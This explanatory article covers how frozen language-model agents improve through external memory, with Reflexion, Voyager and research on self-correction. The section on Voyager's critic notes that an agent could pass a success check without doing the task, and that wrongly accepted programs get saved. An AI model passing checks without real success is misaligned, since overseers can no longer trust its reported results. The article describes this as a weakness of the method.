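# How frozen language models improve through external memory: Reflexion, Voyager, algorithm distillation and the search for model failures

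## How a model with fixed weights can still change what it does

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its input and on its weights, the numbers its developers set during training. Most people who build agents with a language model leave the weights alone because changing them is slow and expensive. An agent can still do better on its tenth try at a task than on its first if the model's input includes some record of the earlier tries. Since 2022, researchers have built agents that work this way for simulated household chores, programming exercises and the video game Minecraft. Researchers can also use the same method to search for inputs that make a model fail.

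### Weights, context and in-context learning

A language model computes its output using numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training works by measuring the error in the model's output, computing how changing each weight would affect that error, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use.

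The context is the text or data that the model receives when it produces its next output, such as an instruction, a question, some examples or the conversation so far. Its maximum size, the context window, was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 (a token is a word or a piece of one). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, from a prompt $p$ to an answer $a$. Nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because the software around the model pastes them into every new prompt. That software, which also calls tools and keeps track of state, is called a harness.

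A model with fixed weights can perform better when its prompt includes solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 64.3% on a set of trivia questions with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one solved example in the prompt and 71.2% with more examples. The same 175 billion weights produced all three scores. This is called in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in its context, with no change to its weights. The paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

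People wrote the examples in that experiment. An agent that improves over repeated tries has to produce its own examples through trial and error. In 2022, Laskin, Wang and colleagues noted in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* that this had been demonstrated much less often.

### Attempts, trajectories, rewards and policies

The vocabulary for trial and error comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and seeing how well it did. An attempt is one try at a task from start to finish; papers also say trial, episode or rollout. Suppose the task is to put a spatula on a table in a simulated kitchen. The agent receives an observation (a closed drawer), takes an action (open it), receives another observation, and so on. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt:

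$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

A reward is a number that scores a step, such as 1 when the spatula reaches the table and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones counting for less. Feedback includes rewards, but also error messages, test results and written critiques. A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on the agent's current input. Reinforcement learning usually changes a policy by changing weights.

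### The loop

When a model's weights are frozen, any change in its behavior has to come from its input. The harness changes the input by adding entries to the context from an external memory, called the store. The cycle below is close to the one in *Memento-Skills* (2026).

1. A task arrives, and the harness retrieves entries from the store that look relevant.
2. The model acts with the task and those entries in its context until the attempt ends.
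3. A test, a game, a person or another model supplies feedback.
4. The harness, often by calling the same model with a different prompt, turns the trajectory and the feedback into an entry and writes it to the store.
5. The next attempt begins with the changed store.

The robot agent in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) keeps a file of task notes, at most 32,768 bytes long. When an attempt ends, the evaluation server reports success or failure and a score. The model then gets one turn in which it can no longer move the robot and can use only the memory tools, rewriting the notes at most twice. Its instructions are to record what worked, what failed and why, with attempt numbers as evidence.

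In symbols, let $\theta$ be the weights, $x$ the task, $o$ the current observation and $M_k$ the store before attempt $k$. A retrieval rule $R$ picks out some entries, $m = R(M_k, x, o)$, and the model draws an action from

$$\pi_k(a \mid x, o) = p_\theta(a \mid x, o, m)$$

After the attempt, a writing rule $W$ combines the old store with the trajectory $\tau_k$ and the feedback $f_k$:

$$M_{k+1} = W(M_k, \tau_k, f_k)$$

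*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's policy in nearly the same way. The simplest rule for writing to memory is to append each new entry. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the context starts empty and grows by one state, action and reward at every step.

The attempt number $k$ enters only through the store $M_k$, not through $p_\theta$. The agent's policy $\pi_k$, which is what an observer sees, can therefore differ between attempt one and attempt ten while $p_\theta$ stays the same, much as $x + y$ changes when $y$ goes from 1 to 2. Wiping the store returns the agent to its first-attempt behaviour on the same task, and copying the store to a second agent with the same model and retrieval rule transfers the improvement.

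How an agent retrieves its stored entries matters as much as what they contain. *Memento-Skills* describes the agent's policy as an average over these entries, each weighted by its chance of being retrieved. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with entry A in its context and 80% of the time with entry B. If the agent retrieves each entry half the time, it succeeds in 50% of attempts. If it retrieves B nine times in ten, it succeeds in 74%, without any new entries. *Memento-Skills* trains the retriever, so in its system the language model is frozen but the retriever is not.

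A model's output is normally a random draw, so two attempts with an identical context can end differently, and a success after two failures may be luck. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore ties the idea to a trend in which performance improves as information about the task accumulates in the context. Some theory suggests that this is possible. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a network with fixed parameters can carry out something like a learning update within a single pass over its input. Experiments are needed to show whether a given language model does anything similar with a page of notes.

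### Trajectories, lessons and skills

Methods differ mainly in how they write past attempts into the context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) represents the context as a series of segments $\phi(\tau_i, r_i)$, one for each past attempt $\tau_i$ and its reward $r_i$, where $\phi$ is whatever procedure the method uses to turn the attempt into text.

At one extreme, $\phi$ copies the attempt almost word for word, and the entry is a raw trajectory. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) value such entries as concrete evidence, which the agent can imitate directly, but point out that they are hard to search and take up a lot of the context window. Raw trajectories also preserve every mistake the agent made.

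A lesson is a short text distilled from one or more attempts. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from school arithmetic. Henry and three friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each, so each person gets 56 divided by 4, or 14 slices. It is easy to forget Henry and divide by three. The system compares a good and a bad solution and stores two rules: count everyone who gets a share, and do not count only the "friends". These rules apply directly to a problem about cousins and cake, for which a transcript of the pizza calculation would be of limited use. However, the system can learn a wrong lesson if it misjudges which solution is good. It has no answer key and chooses by majority vote among the model's own answers, so if enough of them share a mistake, it would store a rule based on that mistake.

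A skill is a stored procedure, usually a program, that has worked and that the agent can call again. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) mentions a function that crafts a stone shovel in Minecraft. Unlike a lesson, which the model has to interpret each time, a program can be run directly, and the harness can test it before saving it. However, code written for one situation may break in another.

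The boundaries between kinds of memory are loose. A skill in *Memento-Skills*, for example, is a folder of instructions, prompts and code. The names also vary. Hu and colleagues write about case-based, strategy-based and skill-based memory, while Luo and colleagues distinguish a reflection on one trajectory from "experience" abstracted from many.

### Fine-tuning, test-time training and document lookup

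Fine-tuning also adapts a model to a task, but by training it further and storing what it learns in its weights. This typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more.

Test-time training is easier to confuse with a store, since it too happens during use. In *Select-TTT* (2026) the basic step is

$$W_i \leftarrow W_{i-1} - \eta \nabla_W \mathcal{L}$$

Here $W$ is a small set of "fast weights" (not the writing rule above), $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly those weights reproduce the input just read. This is gradient descent, the method used in ordinary training, applied while the model is working, so the model is not frozen. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) applies it to one existing matrix in each feed-forward block and reports gains for a model of 4 billion parameters on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

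Updating a model's weights and changing its external memory can look alike from the outside. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, place both under "deployment-time self-evolution", but distinguish test-time weight updates, which last for a session, from changes to the harness and its memory, which last indefinitely. A person can also open a text store, read an entry and delete it, which nobody can do with a weight update. And a store works with a model that its user can reach only through a company's interface.

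Document lookup, or retrieval-augmented generation, also leaves the weights alone and shares most of its engineering with an agent's memory loop, since both search a collection and paste the results into the context. Classical lookup systems search a fixed body of documents, whereas an agent's store takes in the results of its own actions. Hu and colleagues concede that the line has blurred and that researchers on both sides claim some of the same systems. A usable test is whether the agent records anything from its attempts, because one that only consults the same manual each time is no better placed on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

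### A lock with ten codes

Suppose an agent must open a lock with ten possible codes, only one of which is right. Without memory, it picks a code at random on every try, with a 1 in 10 chance of success each time, so it needs 10 tries on average. With external memory, it records each failed code and picks at random among the rest. The right code is then equally likely to come up on any of the ten tries, so the average is $(1 + 2 + \dots + 10)/10 = 5.5$ tries.

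| Tries allowed | Opens the lock without memory | Opens the lock when it skips failed codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 100% |

The figures without memory come from $1 - 0.9^n$ for $n$ tries. The agent with a store follows one fixed rule: it picks at random, with equal probability, from the codes not on its list. When the list is empty, each code has a 10% chance of being picked. With four failures on the list, the next try has a 1 in 6 chance of success, and with nine it is certain to succeed.

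The memory nearly halves the average, but it adds only nine percentage points within five tries. The agent with the memory rises from 10% to 50%, and the agent without it rises from 10% to 41% just by trying again. Retrying therefore accounts for 31 of the 40 points gained by the agent with the memory.

The example leaves out lessons that carry over to new tasks. A list of failed codes is useless for a different lock and can do harm. If an agent rules out four codes because they failed on the old lock, there is a 40% chance that one of them opens the new one. But suppose the codes are the digits 0 to 9, and after several locks in one building the agent notes that every code so far was even. If the pattern holds, the next lock has five candidates and takes 3 tries on average, and the note helps from the first try. The robot agent's instructions include a warning against confusing these two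 kinds of knowledge: "Coordinates measured in one scene are not commands for another scene."

Stored skills do transfer in practice, but unevenly. *Memento-Skills* reports test accuracy 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points above a static baseline on two question-answering benchmarks, with the strongest transfer where the stored skills matched the benchmark's subject divisions.

### Three systems

In Reflexion, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained language model write a short critique of each failed attempt, then added it to the model's context for the next attempt. The model's weights stayed fixed, and only the store of critiques changed.

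Voyager, a Minecraft agent built by Wang and colleagues, saves each program that completes a task so that later programs can build on it. Here too, the researchers trained no models. They used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to write the programs, and its weights stayed fixed.

For algorithm distillation, Laskin and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, on records of reinforcement-learning programs getting better at many simple tasks. They then froze the transformer's weights. On new tasks, it still improved from attempt to attempt, though its context contained only its own recent observations, actions and rewards.

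## Turning a failed attempt into a written lesson: Reflexion

In many tasks, an agent learns at the end only whether it succeeded. If it failed, it doesn't know which of perhaps thirty actions was the mistake. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and their usual methods need many attempts to solve it. Shinn and colleagues tried to solve it in a handful of attempts with Reflexion's written critiques.

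### Three roles and a short memory

Reflexion has three parts. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator scores the finished attempt and, depending on the task, is another model, a few lines of code or a comparison with an answer key. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the stored lessons, then writes a short first-person text about what went wrong and what to do instead.

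With $M_k$ and $\tau_k$ again standing for the store and the trajectory, $r_k$ for the score and $G$ for the self-reflection model, the new lesson and the new store are

$$s_k = G(\tau_k, r_k, M_k), \qquad M_{k+1} = \text{the last } \Omega \text{ entries of } (M_k, s_k)$$

The limit $\Omega$ was three lessons for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming, because the models of the time had small context windows. With so few lessons, the actor doesn't need to search them, and all of them go into its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

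A lesson helps only with later attempts at the same task. Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this limit in *METAREFLECTION* by merging lessons from many tasks into shared instructions.

### The mug and the desk lamp

One of the paper's examples comes from AlfWorld, a set of simulated households that an agent explores by typing commands. The task is to "examine the mug with the desklamp" in a room with a bed, two desks, six drawers and some shelves. The actor uses ReAct, a prompting format in which the model writes out its thoughts between actions.

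In the first attempt the agent searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the game lists a mug and a desk lamp among other objects. It takes the mug and writes that it must now find a desk lamp, although there is one on desk 1. At desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, it writes that it has found a desk lamp and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

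The self-reflection model then writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that next time it will go to desk 1, where the lamp was. In the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The lesson worked, but its diagnosis is doubtful. The order of the search did not cause the failure, since the mug and the lamp were on the same desk and the second attempt still picked up the mug first. The only useful part was the lamp's location, which would not help in another room.

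An attempt can succeed even when the lesson before it is wrong. In another example, the question is about an actor's role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent looks up Gorden Kaye and incorrectly answers with his role. The lesson printed with the example is to look up Kaye, but on the second attempt the agent looks up a different actor, Sam Kelly, and answers correctly.

### Household tasks

Shinn and colleagues ran the agent on 134 AlfWorld tasks, with GPT-3 as the language model. The simulator reports only whether a task is complete, so the agent needs another way to detect that it is stuck. The researchers tried using a language model to classify the attempt, and they also tried a hand-written rule. The rule triggered a reflection if the same action kept getting the same response for more than three cycles, or if the attempt went past 30 actions.

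When the comparison agent got stuck, it also reset the room and started again, but it didn't write a lesson. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the lessons from the effect of extra tries, which few of the paper's other experiments do.

With the hand-written rule, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. The comparison agent stopped improving between its sixth and seventh trials, and the paper gives the final gap as 22 percentage points. The comparison agent often acted as if it held an object that it had never picked up, and the lessons removed almost all of these errors. The lessons also helped with searching, because an agent that has noted which cupboards it has checked can cover a large room over several attempts.

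### Questions with an answer key

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In one version the agent searched Wikipedia, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51%. In another version the prompt already contained the relevant passages, and accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the answer key and reported whether it matched. The agent retried a question until it had failed three times in a row.

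Agents that retried without lessons solved none of the questions they had first got wrong. This is surprising because the researchers sampled the model at temperature 0.7, at which its answers vary, so a few retries should have succeeded by luck.

In a second comparison, the researchers gave one agent the transcript of its most recent attempt, and gave another the transcript and a written lesson. The lesson raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, which is only eight questions on this 100-question test. Both agents' answers had been checked against the same answer key, so the gain comes from the written explanation and not from knowing that the last answer was wrong.

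How much an answer key reveals depends on the question. One example in the appendix asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty, which is incorrect. On its next attempt, it counts seven bands for each man and answers Craig, which is correct. Because there were only two options, marking the first answer incorrect was enough to identify the right one. Another example asks for a series of battles in the American Revolutionary War. The agent incorrectly names a single battle, then reads the question more closely on its next attempt and names the whole campaign. In this case, the verdict showed only that the first answer was wrong.

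### Programs and self-written tests

For each programming problem, GPT-4 wrote up to six unit tests, each checking that the program gives the expected output for some input. The computer ran the program against these tests, and the agent wrote a lesson about any failures. The agent had no access to the benchmark's own tests until the final scoring.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one try | Reflexion | Programs that passed the agent's tests but were wrong | Programs that failed the agent's tests but were right |
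|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |
| Leetcode, hard problems, Python | 7.5% | 15% | not reported | not reported |

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems. The fourth column gives the share of wrong programs among those that passed the agent's tests, and the fifth gives the share of right programs among those that failed them. The Leetcode set has only 40 problems, so the doubled score means the agent solved six problems instead of three.

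When an incorrect program passes the tests, the loop ends and the agent submits the program without writing a lesson. When a correct program fails a faulty test, the agent tries to repair the program. Shinn and colleagues consider the second error less harmful, since the agent may still notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone.

The share in the fourth column also limits how much accuracy can improve. If 16% of the programs that pass are wrong, accuracy cannot exceed 84% even when every program eventually passes. On MBPP Python, GPT-4 reached 80% with one try, so perfect use of the feedback could have added about 4 points. On HumanEval Python, the limit was 99%. The share of passing programs that are wrong cannot fully explain the results, however, because it was just as high on MBPP Rust, where Reflexion gained 4 points from a lower starting score.

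These comparisons give GPT-4 one try and Reflexion several, so the gains could come from the lessons or from the retries. The researchers tested tests and reflection separately on the 50 Rust problems, where the base model solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, the agent solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was finished and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. This suggests that the agent needs both a reliable signal and an explanation of it, but the drop and the gain were only four problems each, which chance could easily produce. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that written reflection did no better than fresh samples in small code models.

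### Two experiments without a gain

Shinn and colleagues also found that Reflexion did not help StarChat, a much weaker open model. It solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. They concluded that only stronger models can write useful corrections.

Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. The researchers stopped after four trials in 100 environments because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They attribute this to the shop's search engine, which requires very varied queries. In AlfWorld the agent can see which actions are available next, but a failed search in WebShop gives it little information about what to search for instead.

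### Where the verdict comes from

Across these experiments, the agent got feedback from five sources, which differ in how reliable they are and whether they exist outside a benchmark.

| Source | Where Reflexion used it | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | AlfWorld | Whether the task is complete | Gives no reason for a failure |
| Hand-written rule | AlfWorld | A sign that the agent is repeating itself or taking too long | Misses failures that look orderly |
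| Self-judgement | AlfWorld | A model's opinion of the attempt | The judge may make the same mistake as the actor |
| Self-written tests | Programming | Failed checks and compiler errors | The tests may be wrong or too easy |
| Answer key | HotpotQA | Whether the answer matches | Unavailable when nobody knows the answer |

When a model writes its own tests, only some of the feedback is independent of the model. A compiler error is a fact about the program, but the expected output in a test is the model's own claim. If the model has misunderstood the problem, the test and the program can contain the same mistake.

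### The objection about answer keys

A few months after Reflexion, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that much of the apparent success of self-correction came from answer keys. They named Reflexion as one of the methods with this problem. If the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the key, the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy can only stay level or rise.

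To test this, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer questions, criticise their own answers and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the models stopped once their answer matched the answer key. In the other, the models kept or changed their answers without the key.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
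| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain turned into a loss. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that Terry, who eats two yogurts a day at four for $5, spends $75 over 30 days. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in it. More neutral prompts did not solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer could be either correct or incorrect, accuracy on school mathematics still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round.

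They also found that some earlier gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task the model had to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made this requirement clear. When they stated it clearly in the first prompt, the first answer covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

Huang and colleagues accept that many real tasks do supply a signal. They call running the code a perfect check when unit tests define what a program should do. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself from its own prompted feedback on general tasks, but wide agreement that models improve when they get reliable feedback from outside. They class Reflexion's games and programming tests as realistic, but its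 HotpotQA test as unrealistic because it relies on the answer key.

That split seems right, and it fits Reflexion's own Rust experiment, in which reflection without tests made the agent worse. The HotpotQA result still shows that adding a written explanation to a correct verdict can help more than the verdict alone. But it is no reason to expect a gain when the model must also judge whether its answer was correct.

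### Fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones

The dispute comes down to two rates. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = f(1-a) - ba$$

With an answer key, the model revises only its wrong answers, so $b$, the share of right answers it breaks, is zero. Without one, revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy $a$ is below $f/(f+b)$, where $f$ is the share of wrong answers it fixes. When GPT-4 already answers 95.5% of questions correctly, breaking one right answer in twenty loses more correct answers than fixing every wrong answer would gain.

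Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, testing eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common sense. When the models checked their own work, revision fixed 10.8% of the wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the right ones. At those rates, revision would raise a model's score only if its initial accuracy were below about 73%. The check became less reliable when repeated, as the models increasingly failed to recognise the correct answers still in the loop.

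*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern on HotpotQA. On medium-difficulty questions, reflection helped when most or all of a model's candidate answers were wrong, and often did harm when half or more were right. Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors, perhaps because only the hard ones are left. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%.

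The rate $b$ depends heavily on how easy an answer is to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles in which they had to set each variable to true or false to make a whole formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by filling in the values. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers without outside feedback, its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% of all answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

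These results weaken the claim that models cannot correct themselves at all. They support the narrower claim that self-correction works when the model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one.

### What reasoning models changed

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and often check their work along the way. These models can now do much of what Reflexion did between attempts within a single attempt. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Fourteen models without reasoning training often corrected the error in the user's message but missed it in their own output, where their accuracy was on average 64.5% lower in relative terms. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap.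 The usual training examples for such models contain almost no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", but these words are common in examples written by reasoning models.

Planted errors may exaggerate the effect. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4% to 11% of these errors.

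The checking in a reasoning model's chain of thought also changes fewer answers than its length suggests. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, counting everything a model wrote after its first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. Training on examples with more reflection improved the models, mainly by improving their first answers.

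A Reflexion-style loop therefore helps these models less when it supplies no new information. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, reports that the methods improve reasoning models only to a limited extent and take a lot of time. Stav and colleagues likewise saw their smallest gains on reasoning questions in Gemini Pro, the strongest model they tested.

Even a correct verdict does not guarantee a useful lesson. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent original trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. They told each model which of its questions had failed, and the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, since the models revised only failed questions.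 When a new attempt failed, it broke the same rule as before in 84% to 85% of cases after written advice and 89% after a plain retry, so the advice barely changed the kind of mistake. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The study was small, with 64 sessions, and its judges were language models that agreed only moderately with human raters.

### When words teach more than a score

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of why the content of feedback matters so much. Its main example is a problem with $L$ steps and $|S|$ options for each step, like a lock with four dials and ten digits on each. The number of tries needed to open the lock in the worst case depends on the feedback after each failed try.

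| Feedback after a failed try | Tries needed at worst for the lock | Growth in general |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10,000 | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ |
| The position of the first wrong dial | 37 | $\lvert S\rvert L$ |
| The right digit for the first wrong dial | 5 | $L$ |
| The whole code | 2 | constant |

If the agent learns only whether a combination is right, it may have to try every one. If it also learns which dial is the first wrong one, it can solve the dials one at a time, with at most nine failures on each. Each extra dial then adds at most nine failures instead of multiplying the number of combinations to try by ten. In this sense, language feedback can be exponentially better than a score.

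To generalise this, Xu and colleagues describe the agent as choosing among hypotheses about the task. After each action it discards the hypotheses that conflict with the feedback. Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension $d$, is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain to an agent that has understood all the feedback so far. For their algorithm, HELiX, they prove that the total reward lost over $T$ attempts, compared with always acting perfectly, is at most of the order

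$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

where $N$ is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses, and smaller logarithmic factors are left out. Since $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if the feedback lets the agent tell apart any hypotheses that predict different rewards, learning from it is no harder by this measure than learning from the rewards themselves.

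The proofs require three assumptions. The agent must know which actions would be good if a given hypothesis were true. It must be able to check a hypothesis against the feedback. The feedback may be noisy, but on average the true hypothesis must fit it at least as well as any other.

Reflexion often fails to meet the last condition. On HotpotQA, the only outside feedback is one word, "correct" or "incorrect", which is the top row of the table. The self-reflection model then tries to infer where the mistake was or how to correct it, using the trajectory and what it learned in training. A good guess helps the next attempt as much as being told the mistake or correction would, but a bad guess gives the agent false advice.

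Experiments show that a model's attempt to locate its own error can help or hurt. Samanta and colleagues had models find the first wrong step in a solution and continue from just before it. When the steps they kept were free of errors, the new solution was 2.7 times as likely to be right as when an error remained. But in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a model's own hints about where its error lay reduced the share of errors it fixed, from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5. A compiler message or a failed test is safer because it does not depend on the model's guess.

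The theory also suggests a weakness in acting on a single written explanation. The explanation may fit the evidence and still be wrong, and an agent that commits to it has no reason to try actions that would expose the error. HELiX instead has the language model propose several explanations and a best action for each, then scores every action under every explanation. If one action is best under all the explanations, HELiX takes it, and otherwise it explores the most promising option. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing Battleship and Minesweeper, this earned more reward than prompting the model for one explanation and one action at a time. The advantage was large in Minesweeper, where a player has to gather information before acting on it.

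Developers also use written feedback to train models, for the same reason it helps frozen ones. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the theory of Xu and colleagues to training with critiques. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows a model an error message or a judge's comments, records how its predictions change, and trains it to make the changed predictions without the feedback. This puts the lesson in the model's weights, whereas Reflexion keeps it as a few sentences in external memory.

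## Saving working programs and choosing the next task: Voyager

Reflexion's lessons help only with another attempt at the same task, and a person has to supply that task. Voyager, by Wang and colleagues, saves working programs for later tasks and chooses the tasks itself. It plays Minecraft, which suits this kind of agent because the game has no set goal. Players craft materials into tools, and better tools give access to better materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe iron, and an iron pickaxe diamond.

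### Choosing the next task

GPT-4 proposes each task, in a part of the system that Wang and colleagues call an automatic curriculum. Its prompt states an overall goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and describes the agent's inventory, equipment, position and surroundings. It also lists the tasks the agent has completed and failed. GPT-4 replies with some reasoning and one short task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe. The task should suit the agent's surroundings, so an agent that starts in a desert should learn to harvest sand and cactus before it looks for iron. The list of failures shows GPT-4 which tasks are too hard for now, and GPT-4 can propose them again later.

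The prompt includes more information as the agent completes tasks. It includes the full inventory after seven tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. From then on it also includes questions about Minecraft that GPT-3.5 wrote and answered. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid building, planting and trading tasks, because the agent cannot see the screen and would have trouble checking the result.

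### Four rounds of code

For each task, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program, and the harness runs it in the game. If the program fails, GPT-4 gets up to three more rounds to repair it, using three kinds of feedback:

- Messages from the game, such as "I cannot make stone_shovel because I need: 2 more stick".
- Errors from the code interpreter. GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, and after the error it crafted a wooden axe instead.
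- The verdict of a critic, a second GPT-4 prompt that reads the task and the agent's current state, decides whether the agent has succeeded, and if not suggests what to do.

After four unsuccessful rounds, the harness adds the task to the list of failures and asks for a new one.

The critic receives the agent's state only after the program has run, so it has to infer what happened. In the worked examples in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof of killing a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof of eating. An agent that already carried rotten flesh, or was never hungry, could pass these checks without killing or eating anything. The critic can also reject a success. Wang and colleagues mention that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence of beating a spider, but they do not report how often it was wrong.

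In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) gave Voyager screenshots and a newer model, GPT-4o, so that it could build structures. They checked this later version of the critic by hand. It accepted 20 of 50 attempts, but two of the 20, both pyramids, were not real successes. Such errors have lasting effects in Voyager because the harness saves whatever the critic accepts.

### The library

When the critic accepts a program, GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness stores the program under this embedding.

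Voyager finds useful programs for a new task by having GPT-3.5 write a general suggestion for how to solve it. The harness combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, computes an embedding of the combined text, and adds the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings to GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 can then write a new program that calls the stored ones by name. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right program ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5%.

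Some stored programs are fragile. One of the paper's examples, `craftWoodenPlanks`, checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none. However, it does not then update its record of which kind of log it has, so it cannot select which planks to make, and it fails. It works only when the agent is already carrying a log, as it presumably was when the critic accepted the program. Other programs are narrower than necessary. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to write generic functions, but their examples include `smeltFiveRawIron` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`.

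### A wooden pickaxe

The worked examples in Voyager's prompts show how the system acquires one skill, crafting a wooden pickaxe, although they do not come from a single recorded run. After the first program runs, the agent has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The critic rejects the attempt and advises crafting a pickaxe at the table with three planks and two sticks. GPT-4 revises the program, and once the critic finds a pickaxe in the inventory, the harness saves the program as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

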